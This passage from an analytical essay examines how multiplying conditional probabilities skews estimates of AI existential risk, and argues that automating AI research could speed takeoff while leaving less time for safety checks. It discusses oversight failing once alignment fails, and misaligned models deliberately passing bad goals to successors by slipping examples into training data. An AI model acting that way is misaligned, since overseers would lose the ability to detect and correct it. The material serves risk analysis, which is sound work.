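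Choosing them that way is hard, though. By the third stage, current training methods have already failed. Bentham's Bulldog expects several tools to help at that point, including interpretability (studying a model's internal workings) and tests that lead a model to think it could do real harm. But the list also includes more reinforcement learning and training in more varied environments, which closely resemble the methods that have just failed. Someone who gives sophisticated methods a 70% chance of success at this stage needs to have taken that failure into account.

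Estimates also need to account for takeoff speed, which affects two stages. Bentham's Bulldog expects AI to spend years helping with alignment research before it becomes dangerous. He also predicts near misses, arguing that AI is very unlikely to go from harmless to world-ending with nothing in between. Both expectations are less likely to hold if takeoff is fast.

A hypothetical example shows what proper conditioning requires. Suppose that, after the first two stages, takeoff has a 25% chance of being fast. Suppose also that sophisticated alignment methods fail 60% of the time if takeoff is fast and 20% if it is slow, and that people fail to shut the AI down 70% of the time if it is fast and 30% if it is slow. Weighted by the chance of each takeoff speed, these failure rates average 30% and 40%, the same as in the original estimate.

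But once the alignment methods have failed, the chance that takeoff is fast rises from 25% to 50%, because the methods fail more often in fast takeoffs. This raises the chance that people don't shut the AI down from 40% to 50%, and the total from 2.6% to 3.2%. The original 40% might already include this adjustment, in which case the total is still 2.6%. Readers can only judge this from the reasoning behind the 40%, and the post doesn't discuss how failed alignment should change one's view of takeoff speed.

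### Four layers with different challenges

For the four layers of protection described earlier, Cappelen and colleagues write the chain rule as:

P(destruction) = P(science does not stop AI) x P(no ban, given that) x P(alignment fails, given both) x P(oversight fails, given all three)

"AI Survival Stories" estimates existential risk from AI using several sets of inputs for four layers of safety. If each layer has a 90% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the risk over the next few thousand years is 0.01%. If each has a 10% chance, the risk is about 66%. Someone who trusts alignment most might give the layers chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, for a risk of 21.6%.

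The optimist trusts each layer nine times as much as the pessimist does, but estimates a risk 6,561 times lower. Cappelen and colleagues use the formula to show how much confidence a low estimate requires. Someone who is 80% sure that a scientific barrier or a ban will stop AI from becoming extremely powerful must still be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight will work to keep the risk below 5%.

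If the layers face structurally independent challenges, even forecasters who forget to condition each layer's estimate on the earlier ones may not be far off. The challenges do look different. A scientific barrier would have to hold despite huge investments of money and talent, while a ban would require rival countries and companies to stop racing. Alignment has to survive competition between humans and AI for resources and control, and oversight has to work almost perfectly for thousands of years.

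But the layers aren't completely independent. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems in conflict with humanity would be harder to oversee, so whatever defeats alignment also weakens oversight. They doubt that scientific barriers will stop AI partly because AI systems could speed up AI research, and they doubt oversight partly because safety work may struggle to keep up if capabilities grow exponentially. Automated research could therefore defeat the first layer and weaken the last. The formula allows for this only if the oversight estimate is conditional on the other three layers having failed.

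### Why split the question at all

The best-known objection to these estimates is Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy, which covers forgetting to condition each stage's probability on the earlier stages, overlooking other routes to the outcome, and avoiding high probabilities for individual stages. One of his examples was a blog post about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Its author estimated the chance of success by multiplying the chances of avoiding each possible failure.

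Jeff Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his cryonics estimates had been conditional all along. He knew, for example, that a collapse of society would also bankrupt the cryonics organisation, so his number for bankruptcy was the chance that the organisation fails even though society survives. He had also considered other routes to revival and found none likely enough to matter. He admitted that his first version had included too many catch-all categories for "other" failures, which together gave a 75% chance of failure, but he had since fixed this. He also wasn't looking for reasons to say no. He wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up.

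Kaufman conceded, as Carlsmith also warns, that people rarely change their minds enough when they only imagine the earlier stages coming true. He considered this a reason to take such predictions less seriously, but not to stop making them. Working through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect things to go more smoothly than they do.

Kaufman also pointed out that businesses use the same method successfully. If 10% of the visitors to an online shop put something in their basket, and half of those pay, the shop can multiply the two rates to learn that 5% of visitors buy something. He said that estimates made this way do much better than guesses at the overall rate.

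The comparison supports the arithmetic more than it does forecasts about AI. A shop measures the rate for its second stage only among people who have already filled a basket, so that rate is automatically conditional. The shop may also have data from thousands of customers. A forecaster has to imagine a world with misaligned superintelligence and guess what would happen next.

Liam's estimate better answers the worry that long chains always give low probabilities. It uses a list of eleven claims, compiled by the podcast host Liron Shapira, any one of which would be a reason not to expect doom. Examples are that human-level AI isn't coming soon and that aligning superintelligence is tractable. Liam put the chance that all eleven fail at 42.2%, which implies an average chance of about 92% that each claim fails.

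His overall figure is lower, at 17.4%, because he gave 60% of the weight to a group of experienced forecasters whose median estimate was 0.88% by 2050. A year earlier, his overall figure was only 3.38%, although multiplying his stage estimates already gave 37.5%. The rest of the reduction came from adjustments he made afterwards and now considers a mistake.

Carlsmith argues that a bias in stage-by-stage estimates doesn't show that another method is better, and that some outcomes really do require many things to happen. He adds that guessing the answer directly, or squeezing the argument into very few premises, can hide how much has to be true for the conclusion to follow. Someone who feels that Carlsmith's six-premise scenario has a 50% chance may not notice that, even with premise 1 settled, the other five would need to average about 87%. Such high numbers could be reasonable if one cause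 drives all five premises, so that each makes the next nearly certain. But a forecaster who writes the five numbers down has to defend that claim, and a critic can see which numbers to dispute.

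## The case that stage-by-stage estimates come out too low

The chain rule requires truly conditional probabilities, and critics of stage-by-stage estimates doubt that people can supply them. They argue that forecasters' estimates tend to be too low even when the forecasters understand the rule and intend to follow it. Their standard example comes from American politics.

### Six stages for Donald Trump

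In August 2015, Donald Trump led the polls for the Republican presidential nomination, but the statistician Nate Silver gave him a 2% chance of winning it. Silver expected the party to go to great lengths to stop a candidate who was unpopular with independent voters and had once supported abortion rights. According to Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), he gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, which multiplies to 1.6%, or roughly 2%. The reference site Arbital lists the stages as the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire contests, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame.

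By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. A 50% chance of passing each of the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, gave him 74%. Yudkowsky used this gap to illustrate the multiple-stage fallacy. A 74% chance required something like a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and an 80% chance of then winning the convention. He noted that these estimates would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them. Trump won the nomination.

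Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2% was a bad estimate in August, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Yudkowsky allows that a low figure might have been reasonable then. He objects to the estimates for the last two stages, because he suspects that Silver imagined the Trump of 2015 trying to collect delegates in 2016. Silver should have imagined a candidate who had already withstood months of scrutiny and outlasted most of his rivals. Such a candidate probably had some strength Silver had missed that would also help him in the remaining stages.

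Replacing the 25% with 74% and leaving the first four stages at 50% raises the estimate from 1.6% to 4.6%. This is only a rough correction, because the market price also reflected other news since August. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a post on the forum MetaFilter, quotes Silver's later view that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. The six stages would have to average about 70% to produce an estimate of 12%.

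*A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) describes a check that Silver could have made at the time. The other candidates faced similar hurdles, but if all 17 had a 2% chance, their chances would add up to only 34%, even though somebody had to win. Silver could have answered that his reasons applied especially to Trump, but then some of the others must have had much better than even odds at each stage.

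Some critics think stage-by-stage estimates go wrong mainly by ignoring dependence between stages. In an election, whatever helps a candidate win one stage also helps in the next, and the win itself brings momentum. Similarly, automated AI research could make both fast takeoff and misalignment more likely, and a fast takeoff could itself make misalignment more likely.

Dependence between stages may not explain all of Silver's error. *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016) argues that the data had long pointed to Trump and that Silver had gone beyond them. If so, 50% was also too low for some of the early stages, and Silver would have underestimated Trump even if he had conditioned each stage perfectly on the earlier ones.

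### Which of the three errors concerns dependence

Of the three errors in the multiple-stage fallacy, only the failure to update far enough on earlier stages concerns dependence.

Ignoring other routes to catastrophe makes an estimate of total risk too low. It doesn't affect the estimated probability that takeoff is fast, the systems are misaligned and the response fails, because a catastrophe in a slow takeoff is a different event.

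Forecasters who avoid high probabilities can get an estimate that is too low even if the stages are independent. Suppose the right probability for each of three independent stages is 95%, which gives a joint probability of 86%. A forecaster who is reluctant to sound so sure and writes 80% for each will get 51%. That is much too low, even though the correction factor for dependence is 1. The problem grows with the number of stages, since ten stages have to average 93% to give even odds. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

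So a critic can show that an estimate is too low without showing that its premises share a cause. Someone who overlooked a route to the outcome needs to add that route's probability, and someone who was too reluctant to assign high probabilities needs to raise individual numbers. Correcting for dependence between the premises would fix either mistake only by luck.

### How a conditional number becomes a marginal one

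A forecaster estimating the probability of misalignment given fast takeoff first has to ask why takeoff was fast. A likely reason is that AI systems were doing most of the research. The forecaster then has to picture who chose the experiments, who checked the results, and how long anyone tested each model before the next replaced it. Perhaps models reviewed each other's code while people read the summaries. The forecaster needs these details to judge how likely the resulting systems are to be misaligned.

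Forecasters can easily skip these steps. They may be used to imagining a slower world, in which human researchers spend months studying each model and learn from its failures. When told to assume fast takeoff, they may keep this picture and only move the dates closer together. They would then label their estimate "given fast takeoff" when it actually applies to slow takeoff, or to an average over all speeds.

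In the earlier example of a strong driver, where fast takeoff and misalignment each have a marginal probability of 30%, the answer depends heavily on what the forecaster pictures:

| What the forecaster pictures | Probability of misalignment they write down | Resulting joint probability |
|---|---|---|
| A world where takeoff was fast | 51% | 15.3% |
| An average over all speeds | 30% | 9% |
| A world where takeoff was slow | 21% | 6.3% |

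All three forecasters could believe they had followed the chain rule. The third gets an even lower answer than someone who openly multiplies the marginals.

In practice, a forecaster may update only partway. In the same example, the probability of misalignment should rise from 30% to 51% given fast takeoff, and the probability of a failed response should rise from 50% to about 80% given both fast takeoff and misalignment. A forecaster who moves each number only half as far as they should will get a joint probability of 7.9% for the three premises. The correct figure, 12.1%, is about 1.5 times as high. Multiplying 7.9% by the full correction factor of 2.7 would give 21%, which is far too high.

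Laboratory experiments suggest that people update less on imagined evidence than on evidence they have seen. In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024) told participants how many blue and orange balls were in each of two bags. A virtual coin toss selected one bag, and a computer drew a ball from it. Some participants saw the ball's colour before estimating which bag it came from. Others had to say in advance what their estimate would be if the ball were, for example, blue.

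The correct answer is the same either way. Both groups tended to move too little from their starting point of 50%, but having to imagine the colour increased the average distance from the correct answer by more than half. The effect was larger when the colour was strong evidence. This is worrying for AI forecasts because dependence between premises matters most when one is strong evidence about another.

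*Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014), an older voting experiment, supports the same conclusion. Participants could learn something by assuming that their own vote would decide the outcome, but between 50% and 80% of them voted non-optimally, depending on how much feedback they received. They mainly had trouble drawing conclusions from hypothetical events, since they did better with actual ones. Experience and hints didn't eliminate the mistakes.

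A third group in the bag experiment considered both colours side by side. This fully offset the harm from having to imagine the colour when blue was as informative as orange, but it didn't help when one colour was more informative. A forecaster could likewise estimate misalignment for fast and slow takeoff together, but the two speeds probably aren't equally informative. In the moderate-driver example, fast takeoff is five times as likely under high automation as under low, while slow takeoff is only 1.8 times as likely under low automation as under high. Aina and colleagues' results therefore give little reason to expect the comparison to remove the bias.

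Participants in the experiments knew exactly what was in the bags, so there was a correct amount to update. In AI forecasting, nobody knows how strongly takeoff speed and misalignment are linked, and a forecaster who overestimates the link could update too much. Updating too little leaves an estimate too close to the marginal probability, whether the correct figure is higher or lower. If automated research makes alignment easier, a forecaster who updates too little will overestimate the joint probability.

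Long chains make conditioning harder, because one surprise can affect many later stages. Kaufman accounted for one such link in his cryonics estimate when he gave little weight to the possibility that running a simulated brain would cost too much, because any society able to attempt it would probably have very cheap computers. But a commenter on Yudkowsky's post found another link. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that people would successfully freeze him and keep him frozen. If they did, one explanation would be that cryonics had become popular and successful, which would also make revival technology more likely. Kaufman had roughly 30 probabilities to adjust, and the commenter doubted that anyone could check each one against every such explanation.

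### Two critics of Carlsmith

Soares makes a similar argument about AI in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argues that if the world gets through one or two surprising stages, some underlying force is probably pushing it through all of them. The later stages should then be so probable that splitting them further would hardly lower the overall estimate.

He gave his own numbers for the shorter, three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument:

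0.85 x 0.95 x 0.95 = 77%

Carlsmith assigned the three stages probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%. Soares's own numbers gave 77%, which he thought was a bit too low, partly because he suspected himself of committing the multiple-stage fallacy and partly because he saw other routes to catastrophe. To test that suspicion, he quickly assigned numbers to the six-premise version and got 69%. The extra stages lowered his estimate by 8 percentage points, although both versions describe roughly the same event.

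Soares's argument about middling numbers is less convincing. If people tend to say about 50% for everything, six stages give 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worried that the number of stages had largely determined it. But Carlsmith got about 5% from both the longer and the shorter version. A habit of choosing numbers near 50% would have made the shorter version come out much higher, unless Carlsmith's effort to make the two agree hid the effect.

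Dependence also can't explain most of the gap between 5% and 77%. Even if Carlsmith's three numbers were marginal probabilities, rather than conditional ones as he intended, the Fréchet bound would cap the joint probability at 20%, the smallest of the three. For his six-premise version, the cap would be 40%. To reach 77%, he would have to change his mind about the premises themselves. Soares accepts this, and spends most of his comments on disagreements about the premises. For example, he expects AI to pass so quickly from harmless to lethal that a disaster causing a trillion dollars of damage, but not human extinction, would be unlikely to come first.

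That disagreement is partly about dependence between premises. In replies published with the comments, Carlsmith wrote that he was considering a higher number for premise 5, the permanent loss of human power, because it might correlate more closely with premise 4, a trillion dollars of damage. He didn't give a new figure, but raising premise 5 from 40% to 60%, for example, would raise his overall 2021 estimate from 5.1% to 7.7%.

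Carlsmith suggested that fast takeoff and general human incompetence might connect several premises. He was less sure that the difficulty of alignment is connected to the others, because how hard a technical problem is doesn't seem to depend on when AI arrives or how well society responds. A forecaster might still link them by trusting a particular thinker. If Yudkowsky, for example, turned out to be right about one premise, that would be a reason to believe him about the others.

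This kind of link can legitimately raise a forecaster's joint probability even if no physical cause connects the premises. Research automation, by contrast, could change how much time researchers have and who checks the results, which could affect whether they solve a problem of fixed difficulty. The comments offer little support for that mechanism. According to a summary of his replies, Soares neither relied strongly on AI speeding up the development of human-level AI nor ruled it out.

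Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, objected to its framing. He thought asking how a catastrophe might happen leads readers to picture one or a few AI systems taking power, when safety requires a lasting situation in which no developer anywhere releases such a system. He compared this to a board game, where a good player looks for positions from which winning is nearly certain rather than just trying to avoid the next loss.

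The risk depends heavily on the number of developers. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one did so would be 64%. Someone picturing a single careful company might never consider a number that high. Lifland's own probabilities for the six premises were 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%.

Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether the world reaches such a state, but thought that a full account of good outcomes would raise too many other questions, including human misuse of AI. Lifland mainly objects that Carlsmith neglects some actors and sets his probabilities too low. A shared cause of failure would weaken the argument based on the number of developers, because it lowers the chance that at least one of them fails.

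### Harms on the five-stage estimate

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, wrote a long rebuttal to Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% estimate. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy and said he was explicitly conditioning on the failure of the earlier safeguards, but Harms argues that saying so isn't enough.

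Harms's main evidence is that the same reasons for optimism appear at more than one stage. For example, further training appears in both stages about alignment. He suggests merging those two stages, which would give alignment a 91% chance of success on Bentham's Bulldog's numbers. He also asks how catching an AI scheming would repair its goals. Catching one might frighten people into shutting the system down, but the estimate already has a separate stage for that.

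Harms also objects to taking an "outside view" of each step, meaning a general impression of how often such things happen. He imagines someone estimating, one year at a time, the chance that humanity survives the next hundred years with superintelligent AI. Knowing nothing special about 2093, this person gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving that year and every other year, which implies a 63% chance of extinction within the century. But if humanity has survived until 2093, it has probably found a way to live safely with superintelligence, so its chance of surviving another year should be far above 99%.

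The stages in this example are years of survival, so poor conditioning makes the risk of extinction look too high. The bias makes any outcome that requires every stage look too unlikely, whether that outcome is a catastrophe or avoiding one.

Harms would replace the five stages with two questions: whether people will refrain from building superintelligence, perhaps after a frightening incident, and whether things will be fine anyway if they do build it. Bentham's Bulldog's numbers imply about a 97% chance that things will be fine if people build it. Harms regards anything above 95% as overconfident or uninformed. Using fewer stages doesn't prove Harms right, but an optimist then has to defend that 97% directly, whereas each of the five original numbers looks fairly modest.

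He doesn't offer a corrected estimate. His case also doesn't rest on a link between speed and misalignment, since he says the core argument of Yudkowsky and Soares doesn't depend on how fast takeoff is.

### Oversight that depends on alignment

In a commentary on the four-layer model of Cappelen and colleagues, Grossi quantifies one dependence. The calculation starts with a forecaster who knows nothing about the four layers of protection and gives each a 50% chance of failing. The risk of destruction is then 0.5 x 0.5 x 0.5 x 0.5, or 6.25%.

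Grossi points out that people will probably use AI to oversee AI. He divides oversight into methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that don't. If alignment has failed, the first kind can't work. A forecaster with no reason to favour either kind would split oversight's 50% chance of success equally between them, leaving only 25% once alignment has failed. Oversight then fails 75% of the time:

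0.5 x 0.5 x 0.5 x 0.75 = 9.4%

The risk has risen by half, although the paper describes the increase as roughly 33%. Grossi then adds a third kind of oversight, which works only if humanity bans powerful AI. Dividing the 50% equally among the three kinds leaves about 17% for the methods that could still work and raises the risk to 10.4%, about 1.7 times the original.

This is a close published parallel to correcting for a shared cause. One failure, the lack of aligned AI, disables part of a second layer that seemed separate. Automated research could create the same problem if developers relied on AI systems to verify each new model, because hidden misalignment in those systems would weaken the checks.

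The size of the correction depends on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to prefer any of them. Grossi admits that the principle is controversial. One problem is that the answer changes with the list of possibilities. Suppose the forecaster divides oversight into one kind that needs aligned AI and three that don't, such as human inspection, physical off-switches and limits on computing power. An equal split across the four gives a risk of 7.8%, compared with 12.5% if all oversight needed aligned AI.

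The principle can also bring the estimated risk close to zero. Grossi supposes there are four survival stories that nobody has thought of yet. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the estimate falls from 6.25% to 0.39%. He takes this as a sign that no sensible number exists for unknown safeguards. The example also shows the problem of middling numbers again, since each stage added at 50% halves the result, whatever the stage is.

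The recalculation also depends on what the first 50% meant. Cappelen and colleagues ask how likely oversight is to work once alignment has failed. Someone who answered 50% to that question should already have excluded methods that need aligned AI, so reducing it to 25% would count the dependence twice. The 50% can't be an average across alignment success and failure either, because Grossi assumes that oversight is certain to work if alignment succeeds. With a 25% chance if alignment fails, the average is 62.5%. His revision therefore changes the overall reliability of oversight as well as its dependence on alignment.

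Grossi also describes a link that involves research automation directly. In his scenario, a frightening incident leads to a ban and funding disappears, but AI becomes extremely powerful anyway, mostly by improving itself. Human methods of control would by then be out of date, so the failed ban would have made oversight harder. He doesn't assign this scenario a probability.

### How much to correct

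Knowing that estimates tend to be too low isn't enough to work out how much to raise them. Silver later raised his estimate at least fivefold, while Carlsmith roughly doubled his. The same corrections would raise a 5% estimate to at least 25% and about 10%, respectively, and neither isolates the effect of dependence.

It is also unclear how often the method fails. Kaufman pointed out that Yudkowsky had given only two examples, one of which was Kaufman's own disputed estimate. Another reader recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used staged estimates all the time and had good records. This is also an anecdote, but it concerns people whose predictions were scored. Other commenters on Yudkowsky's post complained that the name makes it too easy to dismiss any staged estimate without finding a mistake in it.

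People who know about the bias can also overcorrect. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post by the blogger TFD, describes the opposite error, in which someone lists many routes to an outcome, slightly overestimates each, and gets a total that is far too high. With ten mutually exclusive routes, an error of 2 percentage points on each adds 20 points. TFD says people rarely do this sum explicitly and more often just call the case "disjunctive", which leaves no numbers to check.

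Critics of staged estimates sometimes use the reasoning they object to. Harms argues that shutting down a dangerous AI would require five things: the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. At 80% each, the chance of all five is about one in three, well below the 60% that Bentham's Bulldog gave. Harms is partly using his opponent's own method to argue against him. But a sufficiently terrible incident could make all five much more likely, so one in three could be too low for the same reason Harms gives elsewhere.

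Soares gives another example, as an illustration rather than his own estimate. To survive, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that survival probably doesn't require all three. For instance, a competent field might manage with less time, or an easy problem might not need a very competent field.

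Carlsmith's suggested remedy is to make the shared cause a premise. Silver could have asked how likely Trump was to be a very effective campaigner, and then estimated his chances with and without that advantage. The same approach works for research automation. In the strong-driver example, high automation has a 50% chance, and under it the three premises have probabilities of 55%, 55% and 80%:

0.5 x 0.55 x 0.55 x 0.8 = 12.1%

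The low-automation case adds only about 0.03%. The forecaster no longer has to infer from a fast takeoff how automated the research was, because the first premise already specifies it. They still have to judge how automation would affect each of the other premises, and a mistake there could make the estimate too high or too low.

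## The case that automated AI research raises takeoff speed and misalignment together

Research automation can link the premises only if it changes the probability of at least two of them. People who think it does argue that automated researchers would speed up AI progress, let more misaligned systems through, and leave the rest of the world less able to respond. Measurements support the first claim, but the other two rest mostly on reasoning about what happens when checks can't keep up.

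### How AI research speeds itself up

A company can run only as many AI researchers as its chips allow. If those researchers find a way to do the same work with half the chips, the company can run twice as many researchers, and they may find the next improvement sooner. But they find the easy improvements first, so each one tends to take more work than the last. Progress accelerates only if the extra researchers more than make up for the extra work.

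Forecasters express this balance as the returns to research, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. The value of r is 1 if doubling the effort doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and their number rises in proportion to software efficiency. If r is 1, doubling the total effort doubles the number of AI researchers. The next doubling needs twice as much work, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes just as long. In general, each doubling of effort takes 2^(1 - r) times as long as the one before.

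The table below shows the effect over a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency, if the first doubling of effort takes six months and the company never gets more chips. The six months and the 1,000-fold gain are invented.

| r | Length of each doubling of effort | Time for efficiency to rise 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% longer than the last | 40 years |
| 1 | Same as the last | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter than the last | 2.6 years |
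| 2 | Half the last | Just under 1 year |

An r above 1 therefore means progress accelerates, but not necessarily that takeoff is fast. The pace of research when AI takes it over can matter as much as r. With an r of 1.2, for example, the gain would take under 11 months if the first doubling took two months instead of six.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of r for AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates that better algorithms made AI 700 times as efficient between 2019 and 2026, doubling its efficiency about every nine months. But companies also added researchers and chips during those years, so the trend alone doesn't show the returns.

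The same paper describes a stricter test, in which a 1% larger stock of ideas must speed up new discoveries by more than 1% while the number of researchers stays fixed. Traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors clearly fail it. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find that progress wouldn't sustain its own acceleration without further feedback loops. The test leaves out one such loop, an AI workforce that grows as software improves. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the experts' disagreement to a lack of strong evidence, and argues that work on the question has so far relied on flawed data and models.

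Even with a high r, human work could hold research back. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research in which people still do some of the tasks. The model implies that a lasting acceleration requires AI to become both cheaper to run and able to do new tasks. If AI only gets cheaper, the human tasks eventually limit research. If it only learns to do new tasks, research could achieve more, but the company doesn't have enough AI researchers to reach that potential.

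A shortage of chips could also slow research, because researchers need them to test their ideas. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of the research group Forethought, argues that better algorithms have historically also reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs. AI researchers could also get more out of the same chips by choosing better experiments.

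### Research taste and the chance of a fast takeoff

Research taste is the skill of choosing a direction, picking experiments and learning from the results. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation by the AI Futures Project, which also produced the scenario *AI 2027*, treats taste as the main driver of a fast takeoff. Once AI has automated coding, further improvements in coding help less and less, because the supply of chips limits the number of experiments.

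The model's fastest takeoffs usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which each doubling of research speed comes sooner than the last because of better research taste alone. This happened in 38% of the simulations that used the estimates of Eli Lifland, the forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, but in his median case each doubling took 20% longer than the last.

With Lifland's estimates, the model gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of full coding automation and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model omits the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Coding is only part of research, so a company would probably automate it before it had human-level AI researchers. Reaching superintelligence within a year of full coding automation would therefore count as a fast takeoff,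 and so would taking slightly longer in some cases. So Lifland's chance of a fast takeoff is probably a little above 30%.

In 17% of the simulations, doublings sped up at least as sharply as in the project's earlier model. The share was 35% among simulations in which AI surpassed human coders by 2027. Early automation and fast takeoff share a driver in the model, because some inputs make automation more powerful both before and after AI surpasses human coders. The project also chose to correlate progress in coding with progress in taste. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, isn't sure the correlation is right. He suspects that a late takeoff could be extremely fast, because so many chips would have accumulated by then.

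The project has since lowered its estimate of the probability of very fast takeoffs. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the model now includes the time needed to train a new AI system before it can benefit from a new method. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, also gave a 25% chance that unknown delays would prevent a takeoff shorter than six months.

The update's forecasts also assume progress as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowdown. A forecaster who uses them for premise A needs to allow for a slowdown separately. Suppose fast takeoff has a 30% chance if nobody intervenes and no chance if somebody does, and that intervention has a 20% chance. The marginal probability of fast takeoff is then 24%. Because fast takeoff happens only when nobody intervenes in this example, it would be linked to failed response even if automation had no direct effect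 on the response.

All these figures depend heavily on judgement. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, criticises the AI Futures Model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) for being too sensitive to one of its 33 parameters, which describes how quickly the length of tasks that AI can complete will grow. Changing that parameter could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has only eight parameters and still predicts almost complete automation of AI research around 2032.

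### How good AI has become at choosing experiments

The AI Futures Project now relies most on estimates of how much AI speeds up coding at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI currently doubles coding speed, that the excess over normal speed doubles every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would mean full automation. On those numbers, full automation would take about 21 months. The evidence for the current speed-up is poor. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4x in April 2026, while a METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

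*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) provides better evidence about taste. It tested 20 AI models on eight research problems, including choosing training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, but a separate coding agent, the same for every model, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the models were compared with the best human attempt on each problem.

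The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically reached the same score with less than half the computing time. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

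Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into the AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's estimates from August 2026 for everything else. The chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, which assumes that the trend continues, that it also holds for the much larger experiments at AI companies, and that AI improves just as quickly at choosing which problems to work on. Lifland, who had seen preliminary results from the benchmark, raised his estimate of how fast taste improves only slightly, from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale.

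Other results from the benchmark are less dramatic. The quality of the models' final solutions, ignoring how long they took, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 submissions by originality, and it found none with a component new to the literature. They also hid the scoring method on four problems, a condition common in real research. This roughly halved the efficiency of the two models they tested, although four problems are too few to be sure of the drop.

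*rTaste* (2026) tests a more open-ended kind of judgement. AI agents read a new paper, propose five cheap experiments, predict their outcomes and rank them. The predictions beat a base rate, and the agents' top choice matched the human or AI auditors' favourite more often than chance would explain. But there was no evidence that this choice was better than the first experiment the agent had written down. The driver is therefore clearly growing for problems with a clear score, but the evidence is weaker for the rest of research.

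Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their trend to the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In that model, AI contributes too little to research for progress to sustain itself without better taste. With better taste, progress sustains itself across most of the plausible range, but only if AI directs every experiment and the company spends nothing on human researchers. If a third of the research budget still goes to people, progress sustains itself in only the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget.

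If this is right, progress takes off only when people have almost left the research process, and by then they are in a poor position to notice what is going wrong.

### Less time to check each step

Automation could also leave less time to verify alignment. Suppose, for illustration, that each step up in capability takes nine months of research and that properly checking the resulting model takes six. Developers then finish checking each model for flaws three months before its successor is ready.

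Now suppose automation triples the speed of research, so a new model arrives every three months, but checks still take six months. Even if the company has enough people to check several models at once, two newer models are ready by the time it finishes checking each one. If a single team checks them in turn, it falls further behind, and after two years it has checked three of the eight models built.

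The company could instead wait for each check to finish before starting on the next model. A full cycle would then take 15 months before automation and nine months after it. Research would be three times as fast, but overall progress would be only 1.67 times as fast.

A developer who insists on full checks gives up much of the speed that automation offers. A fast takeoff is therefore evidence that developers did not wait for slow checks, so it should raise a forecaster's estimate of misalignment even if speed itself does not make the systems worse. The argument fails if automation speeds up the checks as much as the research.

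The company could also shorten each check from six months to three. Suppose one step in ten introduces a serious flaw in a model's goals, and a six-month check catches 80% of such flaws. If each half of the six-month check catches the same share of the flaws still present, a three-month check catches 55%. The chance that a step leaves an undetected flaw then rises from 2% to 4.5%.

These probabilities are small for a single step, but a takeoff may involve many. How quickly the risk builds up depends on whether a flaw in one model carries over to the next.

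### Models that build and check their successors

AI models already write much of the code used to train new models. In a heavily automated company, they might also write the training data, grade the new model's answers and run its safety tests. A model with a bad goal could pass it on deliberately, for instance by slipping examples into the training data. It could also pass it on by accident, if it grades answers by its own flawed standards and the new model learns to meet them.

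Take the earlier example over ten steps. If every model starts afresh, only a flaw in the last one matters, and the risk is 2% with six-month checks or 4.5% with three-month checks. If instead every undetected flaw carries over and no later check finds it, a single miss at any of the ten steps is enough:

six-month checks: 1 - 0.98^10 = 18%

three-month checks: 1 - 0.955^10 = 37%

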